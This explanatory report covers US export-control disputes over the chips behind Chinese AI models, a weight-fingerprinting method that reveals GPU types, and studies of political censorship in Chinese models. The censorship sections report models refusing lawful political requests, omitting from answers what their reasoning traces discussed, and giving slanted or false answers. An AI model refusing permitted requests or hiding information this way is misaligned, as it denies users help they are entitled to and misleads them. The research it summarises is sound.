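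Journalists disagreed about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says the model "ultimately, was still trained on Nvidia chips". Quartz (2026) said that nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much of the work each company's chips had done, which is the most defensible of the three claims. Part of the confusion comes from the word "runs", because a finished model can run on Huawei chips whatever hardware its makers used to train it.

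The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* is the closest DeepSeek has come to saying which chips trained the model. *DeepSeek-V4* says the company validated one technique, which lets chips calculate while they exchange data, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The speed gains it reports are for running the model, including the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates many attempts. It doesn't say whether either company's chips were used for pre-training.

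The report does contain some indirect evidence of Nvidia hardware. To make training give identical results each time, the engineers gave every "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processing unit on its chips) its own storage during the backward step. Code elsewhere in the report uses a form of shared memory that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. So DeepSeek evidently wrote training code for Nvidia chips, and some of its code for Hopper or something newer. This evidence can't distinguish a lawful H800 from a forbidden Blackwell, and it doesn't rule out a substantial contribution from Huawei.

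Huawei made its claim under its own name, but it wants to prove that its chips can replace Nvidia's. The claim covers only part of the training of the smaller model, Flash. Huawei's claim and the American official's claim about Blackwells could both be true, because DeepSeek may have used different chips for different models or stages.

A team led by Huawei later post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. James (2026) reported the work in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is a technical paper on post-training the V4 family on Ascend machines. This work makes it more believable that DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips for post-training. It is weak evidence about pre-training, which takes much longer, and no evidence of what DeepSeek actually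 did.

DeepSeek's later moves suggest a gradual change of supplier. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend versions of several of its software tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect the lab to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or perhaps 2027, so they evidently don't think it did so for V4. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report of that plan, which came from unnamed industry sources. The report agrees with what The Information heard about Liang's remarks to investors, but a plan for V5 is weak evidence about V4.

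### What Washington did with its claims

Officials have given Congress more detail than they have given the public. In April 2026 the CIA, the NSA and two government departments held a classified briefing for two House committees. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) then published a statement in which the two chairmen accused China of cheating "through smuggling, distillation, and remote access of U.S. technology". The statement shows that the chairmen found the briefing persuasive or useful, but they named no lab and gave no number of chips. They also listed remote access beside smuggling, although the law then treated the two very differently.

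The administration was slower to punish individual labs than to accuse them. In February the official who described the Inner Mongolia cluster wouldn't say whether the news would affect a decision on letting DeepSeek buy H200s. In June the government decided not to blacklist DeepSeek for now. Officials might hesitate because they doubt their evidence, want to protect its source or are negotiating with Beijing over something else. The decision therefore doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it means the accusation wasn't tested as it might have been if the government had imposed a formal penalty.

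In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, not directly on the lab that rents them.

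The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 performs 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would give it a score of about 12,000. The threshold is therefore about 1,000 H800s, or half the cluster that trained V3. Data centres that operate as a unit count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by dividing the chips among buildings.

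The rule took effect on November 19, but data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department also made claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals had been legal, but Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". For the Thai half of Kratsios's accusation, this means that even a signed rental contract in Moonshot's name might not prove a breach.

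### The licence records and the Nvidia affair

The same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the most detailed public records so far of licensed sales. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter, for export between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Inquisitr lists several of the buyers:

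| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

These records are the best evidence for any of the routes because they come from the government's own files, but they show approvals, not deliveries. As of May 11, the files listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China, so some chips did ship. The company says it has since stopped shipping H200s there. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. The four buyers in the table account for 31% of the approvals, so his figure probably describes what those companies were allowed to buy, not what they received.

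Alibaba has approval for more than 36 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. An investigator who found H200s in an Alibaba data centre, or signs of them in a Qwen model, would also need to know when Alibaba obtained the chips and whether it kept to the licence to prove anything illegal. In 2024, the same discovery would have been strong evidence of a breach, at least if the chips were in China.

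A licence application doesn't prove that the buyer is honest either. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts". He didn't say that the department had approved sales to them. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia defended the process, saying that the review took more than six months and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. It also said its H200 shipments were legal.

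The records came out during a scandal that drew far more attention. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, and returned as chief executive later in November. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reports an allegation that the relationship aided at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments to China. The affair gives critics a reason to distrust Nvidia's assurances about smuggling, including its reply to the story about dismantled Blackwells. But nobody has publicly traced the chips in the alleged shipments to DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other particular lab.

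On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies its chips' locations. If widely used, such a tool could expose the kind of smuggling that The Information described, because a dismantled server would stop reporting from its approved site. It wouldn't reveal that a Chinese lab was renting chips abroad, since a chip in Thailand reports the same location whoever rents it.

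## Identifying chips from a model's published weights

Shipping records and court cases seldom connect chips to a particular lab. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, started instead with the models that the labs had published. In the report that Unemployment Labs released on November 12, 2026, DePue described traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

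Labs often don't disclose their hardware, so a method that identifies chips from the weights alone could supply much of the missing information. According to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, there is no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40% of the models in its analysis.

### How a chip's core count affects the starting weights

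Before training begins, the software gives every weight a starting value that looks random. An algorithm computes these values from a single number called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment. In PyTorch, the most common training software, the algorithm is called Philox, as Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

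A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among parallel workers called threads. The seed fixes a separate list of numbers for each thread. The threads fill one slot each, in order, and then go round again with the next number on their lists. Suppose there are ten slots to fill, and A2 stands for the second number on thread A's list:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
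|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 |
| Five threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |

The two rows match only in the first four slots. After that, they share most of their numbers but in different places. Someone with a finished row and the seed could find the number of threads by trying each possibility.

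A PyTorch forum user came across this effect on real hardware and described it in *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*. The user generated a million numbers from one seed on several Nvidia chips and printed those around position 125,952. On a 3090 and an A100, the two numbers just before that point were the same, and the two just after it were different. The 3090 has 82 processor cores (streaming multiprocessors), each of which can run 1,536 threads, for a total of 125,952. The outputs therefore start to differ exactly where the 3090's threads begin their second round.

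PyTorch's source code explains why. In Debian's *rng_prims.py*, a copy of one of its files, the software groups threads into blocks of 256 and limits the number of blocks to what the chip's cores can hold at once. A core on a Hopper or Blackwell chip holds 2,048 threads, or eight blocks, so the number of threads for a large job is 2,048 times the number of cores:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
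| H800, H100 SXM, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The limit matters only when there are more values to generate than threads, so a small grid of weights would come out the same on all these chips. The grids in frontier models are usually large enough for the limit to matter. Each expert grid in DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 14.7 million weights, so each thread on a Hopper chip would have to generate about 54 of them.

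According to PyTorch's documentation, the same seed is guaranteed to produce the same random numbers only "in the same environment". A reply in the forum thread *A6000 produce wrong results* says explicitly that the numbers may differ between GPU models.

### Recovering the traces after training

Training changes most weights many times, leaving them only faintly related to their starting values. A few stay almost exactly the same, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training text. According to Owen, DePue tried many combinations of seed and thread count and chose the one that best reproduced what remained of the starting values. DePue then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search had not used.

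A faint relationship is enough because there are so many weights. Correlation, written *r*, is 0 when two lists of numbers have no relationship and 1 when they match perfectly. If a guess at the starting values is wrong, *r* will still differ slightly from zero by luck, typically by about 1/√*n* for a list of *n* weights. Dividing *r* by that amount gives the strength of a match in standard deviations, or sigma:

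**sigma ≈ r√n**

A correlation (*r*) of only 0.01 over 100 million weights gives 0.01 × √100,000,000, or 100 sigma. Weights that training barely changed are far more informative. With *r* close to 1, about 2,400 of them would give 49 sigma.

A convincing match has to score well above five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery in physics, because DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations and some wrong guesses will score well by luck. The best score among *N* independent wrong guesses is about √(2 ln *N*), which is 7.7 sigma for 6 trillion, close to the figure of about 8 that Unemployment Labs gives. The best matches for the six models score between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no individual test in the report scores below 20. A wrong guess would score 20 sigma or more less than once in 10⁸⁸ attempts, so a lucky match is practically impossible even in 6 trillion attempts.

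A high score doesn't rule out a programming error or another chip that arranges the numbers in the same way. Tests on real hardware are more useful for ruling these out. According to the Russian-language account by Antipov (2026), *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 to try to recreate 469 rows of starting weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The B300 reproduced 461 of the rows with a correlation above 0.99, including 445 that were identical to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

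DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result matched every time. One possible test case was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. One phase of its training used the GB200, according to its technical report, and the weights match a chip with 152 cores, as expected for a GB200. This is good evidence, though a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

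DePue published the code and samples of the weights, so others can repeat much of the work. Independent checks matter because DePue's former employer competes with the four labs. On November 16, four days after publication, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings.

### Results by model

| Model | Cores | Matching chips | Chips used in training (best estimate) | Range |
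|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate | |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

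Earlier models from all four labs match Hopper: DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), MiniMax's M2.7 (April) and Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash (August). Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, which supports Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. The six models therefore probably come from five pre-training runs.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of its weights date from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later, on newer machines, and so had access to some Blackwell chips before it released K3. K3 itself matches a chip with 152 cores, which is consistent with the White House's claim in July that Moonshot had used GB300s, but equally consistent with GB200s.

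The newest models that Unemployment Labs could analyse from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained that model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of specialised AI chips. These varied results are reassuring, since a faulty method might have found Blackwell in every model.

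A match with Hopper is little help in determining whether a lab's chips were legal, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores and leave the same pattern, although US rules have treated them very differently. The method therefore can't settle the old argument over whether DeepSeek had thousands of H100s. The only evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s is the company's own statement.

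### How reliable the chip counts are

The estimated chip counts are much less certain than the chip types. DePue used the standard formula for the number of operations in training and assumed the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed.

The estimate for V4-Pro looks reasonable too. Its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so if 2,250 chips completed it in 75 days, each performed about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly twice the speed of V3's H800s, which is believable for a newer generation of chips.

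Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* reports that DeepSeek published the number of training tokens for its models, but DePue had to estimate the number for the other labs. Antipov gives higher chip counts than the table, about 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, perhaps because DePue revised the calculation after publication. Owen notes that DePue has little confidence in the numbers.

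Unemployment Labs also estimated that the chips cost about $70,000 each, based on a Wall Street Journal report that some 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy, and all five together more than $500 million. A lab that rented the chips for three months would have paid only a fraction of that.

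### The AMD alternative

DePue identified one other chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X, whose export to China the US also restricts. An operator can set the MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then arranges the starting values as a Blackwell chip does.

AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results in one step of the calculation. DePue found 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two makers' results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which Owen considers conclusive for that model. The remaining 14 matched neither, possibly because training had changed them slightly.

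The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for them, because an entire cluster would have had to run on non-standard settings. That argument is a little weaker for the four models with 152 cores, because 152 is exactly half of the MI300X's 304 units and so a less arbitrary choice than 148. Other evidence, including the V4-Flash result and the officials' allegations, also points to Nvidia chips for V4-Pro and the Kimi models. The earlier allegations didn't cover MiniMax or Ant Group, so the case against AMD is weaker for their models.

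### From starting weights to training

The pattern shows which type of chip generated the starting weights. The Unemployment Labs report says this "supports, without proving," the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. DePue went further on X, announcing "conclusive forensic evidence" that the "top 4 Chinese AI labs" had built their newest models on Blackwell. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), which quotes the post, calls the evidence circumstantial. The "top 4" is also debatable, because it leaves out Alibaba and Zhipu, whose latest readable models match the Hopper pattern.

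Some journalists didn't make the distinction either. In April, Tom's Hardware credited V4's training entirely to Huawei's chips. In November, it reported strong evidence that Blackwell chips "were used for training" the model. DePue's findings contradict the April story, at least for V4-Flash, but don't fully establish the November one.

Still, the inference is reasonable, because engineers usually create the starting weights at the beginning of a run, on the machines that will do the training. The 24 models with known hardware also support it. If their developers were describing the training hardware, as DeepSeek was with V3, then in every case the same kind of chip created the starting weights and trained the model.

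Chinese labs also have few other chips to choose from. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that the labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. That leaves Hopper as the main alternative to Blackwell. A lab could have created its starting weights on a few Blackwell chips and then trained the model on thousands of older ones, but it would have had little reason to if it had enough Blackwells for the whole run.

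V4-Flash is the hardest case because it has the best evidence for Blackwell, but Huawei says DeepSeek partly trained it on Ascend chips. Both can be true if DeepSeek started the model on Blackwell and moved some of the later work to Ascend. The pattern in the weights can't show how the work was divided or how many chips were used. In principle, one Blackwell could generate all the starting weights, and DePue's counts depend on the assumption that the same type of chip also did the training.

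### Location, ownership and the law

A B300 produces identical numbers in Malaysia and Inner Mongolia, so the weights don't show where the chips were. Kimi K3's developer could easily have rented enough of them. DePue's best estimate for the model is at most 3,000 chips, less than a tenth of the 36,000 ByteDance has planned for Malaysia.

"US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). He said chips could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". He said this before the November rule on overseas data centres.

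Smuggling is possible too. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China, and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. Four of DePue's six models match the chips in those systems, the GB200 and GB300. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). His admission was general and doesn't show how any of these four labs got access. A two-tonne system is easier to rent than to smuggle whole, but smugglers could take it apart, as they allegedly did for DeepSeek.

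Even if investigators found the building, they would still have to find out who owned the chips. If the chips were in China, someone almost certainly broke the export rules, though not necessarily the lab. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and Unemployment Labs knows of no reports that the US government has granted one.

If the chips were abroad, the rule on overseas data centres did not cover these training runs, because all six models were public before it took effect on November 19. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* that the new restrictions will probably slow the development of Chinese models. The rule's threshold is about 1,000 H800s, or fewer Blackwells, because each Blackwell counts for more. By DePue's best estimates, at least four of the five runs were above it. Anyone who now supplies chips to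 an overseas data centre for a similar run by a Chinese lab would need a licence, so traces of Blackwell in a model trained under the new rule will be stronger evidence of a breach.

### How a lab could be misread

The pattern comes from whoever created the starting weights, and developers who build on the model inherit it. For example, the Huawei-led team's post-trained version of V4-Pro should still carry DeepSeek's Blackwell pattern, although the team used Ascend chips for its own work. An investigator who tested only that version could wrongly accuse the team of using banned chips. Comparing seeds helps prevent this mistake, as it did when it linked K3.1 Pro to K3.

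A lab that did use Blackwell could also go undetected. Engineers can generate the starting values on a CPU and copy them to the GPU, which the reply in *A6000 produce wrong results* recommends for getting the same numbers on every machine. The values would then carry no trace of the GPU's core count. A lab that generates them with its own method might also leave no recognisable pattern. The absence of a pattern in LongCat-2.0 is therefore consistent with Meituan's account of its hardware but doesn't confirm it.

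A match with Hopper doesn't rule out training on newer chips, because the lab may have reused old weights. Kimi K2.7-Code would look like a Hopper model to anyone who missed the small part that Moonshot added on Blackwell. The latest Qwen and GLM models could also have been trained further on newer chips without their starting values showing it.

In February an anonymous US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its model. DeepSeek left this sign in, perhaps because its engineers didn't know that anyone could read it. Every lab now knows that it can be read, and hiding it would take little effort. A lab could generate the values on an ordinary processor, or change PyTorch's code so that a Blackwell chip uses as many threads as a Hopper chip. A missing pattern or a match with Hopper will therefore be weaker evidence of which chips a lab used for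 models started after November 2026 than for earlier ones.

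## Testing models for political censorship

Published weights also let outsiders test how a model handles Chinese politics. Anyone can ask a model questions, but it is harder to establish what an evasive answer proves.

### What the Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require generated content to "adhere to core socialist values" (Article 4, English text from Digital Policy Alert). The same article bans content that undermines the socialist system, damages the national image or promotes the division of the state, listing it alongside terrorism and pornography. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Providers registered 238 services in 2024 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large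 language models originating from China*).

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, tests models by asking them about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Euronews (2024) reported that one company's model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". A company that has to guess what is allowed has good reason to restrict more than officials want.

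CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese technical document that names more than 30 risks and includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that developers must filter illegal content out of their training data in several stages. In CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

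The regulator does enforce some of it. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, which affects what a model learns, and that other companies had improved the software that blocks sensitive content, which works on models that are already trained.

### Filters and weights

A filter is a separate program that checks a user's question or the model's answer and blocks, deletes or replaces whatever it catches. It runs on the company's servers, so it isn't included when somebody downloads the model. Censorship that comes from training is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it, including those in foreign companies' products.

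To find out whether a restriction comes from the model's weights or from the company's service, a tester runs the open weights on a private machine, without any of the company's other software, and asks a question that the app refused. If the model still refuses, the restriction is in the weights. If it answers, the company's service probably added the restriction. The comparison works only if the app and the download use the same version of the model.

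Many studies instead use a lab's API, which lets outside software send prompts to the lab's servers. This is cheaper than running a huge model, but the answers may have passed through a filter.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) reported in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek-R1 still censored itself when it ran locally. They knew of no earlier model that did so. Until then, testers had mainly seen this kind of censorship in online chatbots.

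### One question in three places

Take a question about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989.

In a chatbot app, the user may get an apology or lose the conversation. Pan and Xu tested some services by hand and found that the services censored single responses, whole conversations and even accounts. The user can't tell from the screen whether a filter blocked the response or the model itself refused to answer.

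The cause of a refusal is clearer when the model is run locally. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer and called itself an assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". A local copy has no DeepSeek filter, so a refusal like this has to come from training.

R1 refused without producing any reasoning, so the trace doesn't show whether the model has information about the protests. Researchers have since got R1 models to describe the protests in detail, which rules out a lack of information as the reason for the refusal.

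When asked about Taiwan's independence movement, R1 again skipped its reasoning, but this time it wrote a fluent answer that included the claim that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Anyone who counted only refusals would have recorded this as a normal reply.

### Building a fair test

Testers usually start from topics that Chinese censors are known to have suppressed. Pan and Xu took theirs from studies of deleted social media posts, reports by Human Rights Watch and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Naseh and colleagues used the archive of China Digital Times, a media organisation that saves articles deleted from the Chinese internet.

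All models refuse some questions, so a test for political censorship needs neutral questions and foreign models for comparison. Naseh and colleagues examined an older set of 1,156 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the questions asked for harmful help that any cautious model would decline, so the researchers built their own set and dropped every question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe.

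Overall refusal rates can also hide differences in which subjects models refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, more than DeepSeek did in either English (2.5%) or Chinese (2.7%). GPT-5's refusals included articles on political animosity, while DeepSeek's included material on freedom of speech in China.

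Models can answer the same question differently in Chinese and English, and from one attempt to the next. Pan and Xu asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, in a random order.

The last step is scoring the answers. Software can find most refusals by their standard phrases. To detect an omission, the tester needs a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Identifying official phrasing takes judgement, so researchers often have another AI model do it and then check its ratings against human ones. A model can do well on one score and badly on another. When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them and DeepSeek's about 36%, but DeepSeek's gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for Baichuan's. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist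 known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

### Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers

Testers can compare a model's reasoning trace with its answer. If the model discusses a subject in the trace but leaves it out of the answer, the omission can't be explained by the model never having learned about the subject.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive, of which 286 were specific events and 360 were broader issues. Each topic was linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. For comparison they chose 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and internet censorship in Iran. In February and March 2025 they prompted R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to "comment on this social issue in China", leaving out "in China" for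 the comparison topics.

They scored each answer by how many words from the topic's name survived from the trace:

**relevance = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the trace × 100**

If four words of the name appeared in the trace and only one of them in the answer, the score would be 25.

| Result | Sensitive topics (646) | Comparison topics (20) |
|---|---|---|
| API returned an error, "Content Exists Risk" | 4 | 0 |
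| Empty reply | 8 | 0 |
| Relevance of zero: in the trace, missing from the answer | 72 (11.1%) | 0 |

Omission was six times as common as outright refusal. The error messages evidently came from a filter, since a model doesn't produce API errors. The 72 omissions could have come from the model's weights or from DeepSeek's service altering the answer. They mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Topics about courts and police, politics, and history were affected most, while the researchers found no refusals or complete omissions in technology or the environment.

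The score is crude. An answer that discussed a protest without using the words in the protest's name would score zero, while the official reply about Taiwan would pass because it repeats the word "Taiwan". The true rate of suppression could therefore be higher or lower than 11.1%.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to work out what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and compared V3's reply with R1's real answer. For 52 of the specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. On broader issues, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did, and both are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*.

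This part of the audit is less convincing. V3 received the trace but not the original question, and a model given an analysis without a question may well review it. That would help explain why "review" and "objective" were among the words most often missing from R1's answers. V3 is also a DeepSeek model with some censorship, so the comparison would miss anything that both models suppress.

Naseh and colleagues found far more censorship in R1. They wrote 30 questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the categories. They tested R1 itself, and their smaller models censored at most 0.3% of the prompts, so the higher rate can't have come from testing smaller models distilled from R1, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. More likely, the rate was higher because Naseh and colleagues counted official-sounding answers as censorship. They also asked direct questions, which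 may have triggered more censorship than a request for comment.

### Newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a stricter comparison. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and made three versions of each, changing only the names of the cities and the government. They tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 against four American models. These are the refusal rates in English:

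| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked the same about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels. General caution can't explain this, because the requests were otherwise identical.

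The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, although Chinese rules don't bind their makers. This may be because organising a petition in China can be dangerous for the person asking. Naming China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points in the Chinese models, compared with 23 in the American ones.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to help organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government. Researchers had already found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. However, the models refused 42% of critical requests that involved no organising, which is more than that pattern would suggest.

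Liu and colleagues found that the models deflected more often when asked in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels without refusing outright. Deflections made up 23% of answers to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English, though the coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary. The researchers also counted blocks by Alibaba's content filter as refusals, so the results for Qwen don't separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals.

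A broader comparison by the same team was inconclusive. The Chinese models' excess refusal rate over the other models was 18 percentage points higher for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But randomly splitting the eight models into two groups would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Changing a few words in the same request is a much more sensitive test than comparing average refusal rates.

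The rules don't affect all Chinese models equally. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts making various claims. Most Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts making well-founded criticisms of China than posts making comparable harmless claims. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was the exception, although Zhipu operates under the same rules.

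Chinese models may also be shifting from refusing questions to answering them with official framing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials for *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They scored refusal and official framing separately, as did CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, when it measured how often models repeat Chinese state narratives. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose. A user notices a refusal and can look elsewhere, but may not notice a slanted answer. The four models differed in size and design, so Alibaba didn't necessarily intend the change.

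Two American models served as judges, which could have biased the scores towards an American view of what counts as slanted. Human experts agreed with the scores in 89% of a sample of 200 trials. The Chinese models used official framing more often by both judges' scores, but the size of the difference is less certain, because the ratio was 1.6 with one judge and 3.2 with the other.

### What training text can explain

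Decades of censorship have shaped what people publish in Chinese, which affects what a model trained on that text learns. A lab could therefore produce a slanted model without training it to be slanted. Quelle and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* which found that major language models describe governments more favourably when asked in the national language of a country with tight media control.

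A model's answers can even depend on whether a question is written in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, or Traditional ones, which Taiwan uses. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that on a benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty, Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. Moonshot may have trained the model to give approved answers to mainland users. But the model could also have picked up Beijing's position from ordinary training data, since text in Simplified characters mostly comes from the mainland.

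Training text is a weaker explanation for refusals. If it were the main cause, American models should also often refuse questions in Chinese. When Pan and Xu asked 145 questions in Chinese, GPT-4o refused none and DeepSeek refused 36%. Every model refused at least about as often in Chinese as in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the difference between languages. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering.

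The timing is also consistent with the rules having increased refusals. ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the questions in Chinese, the lowest rate of the four Chinese models. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove causation, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

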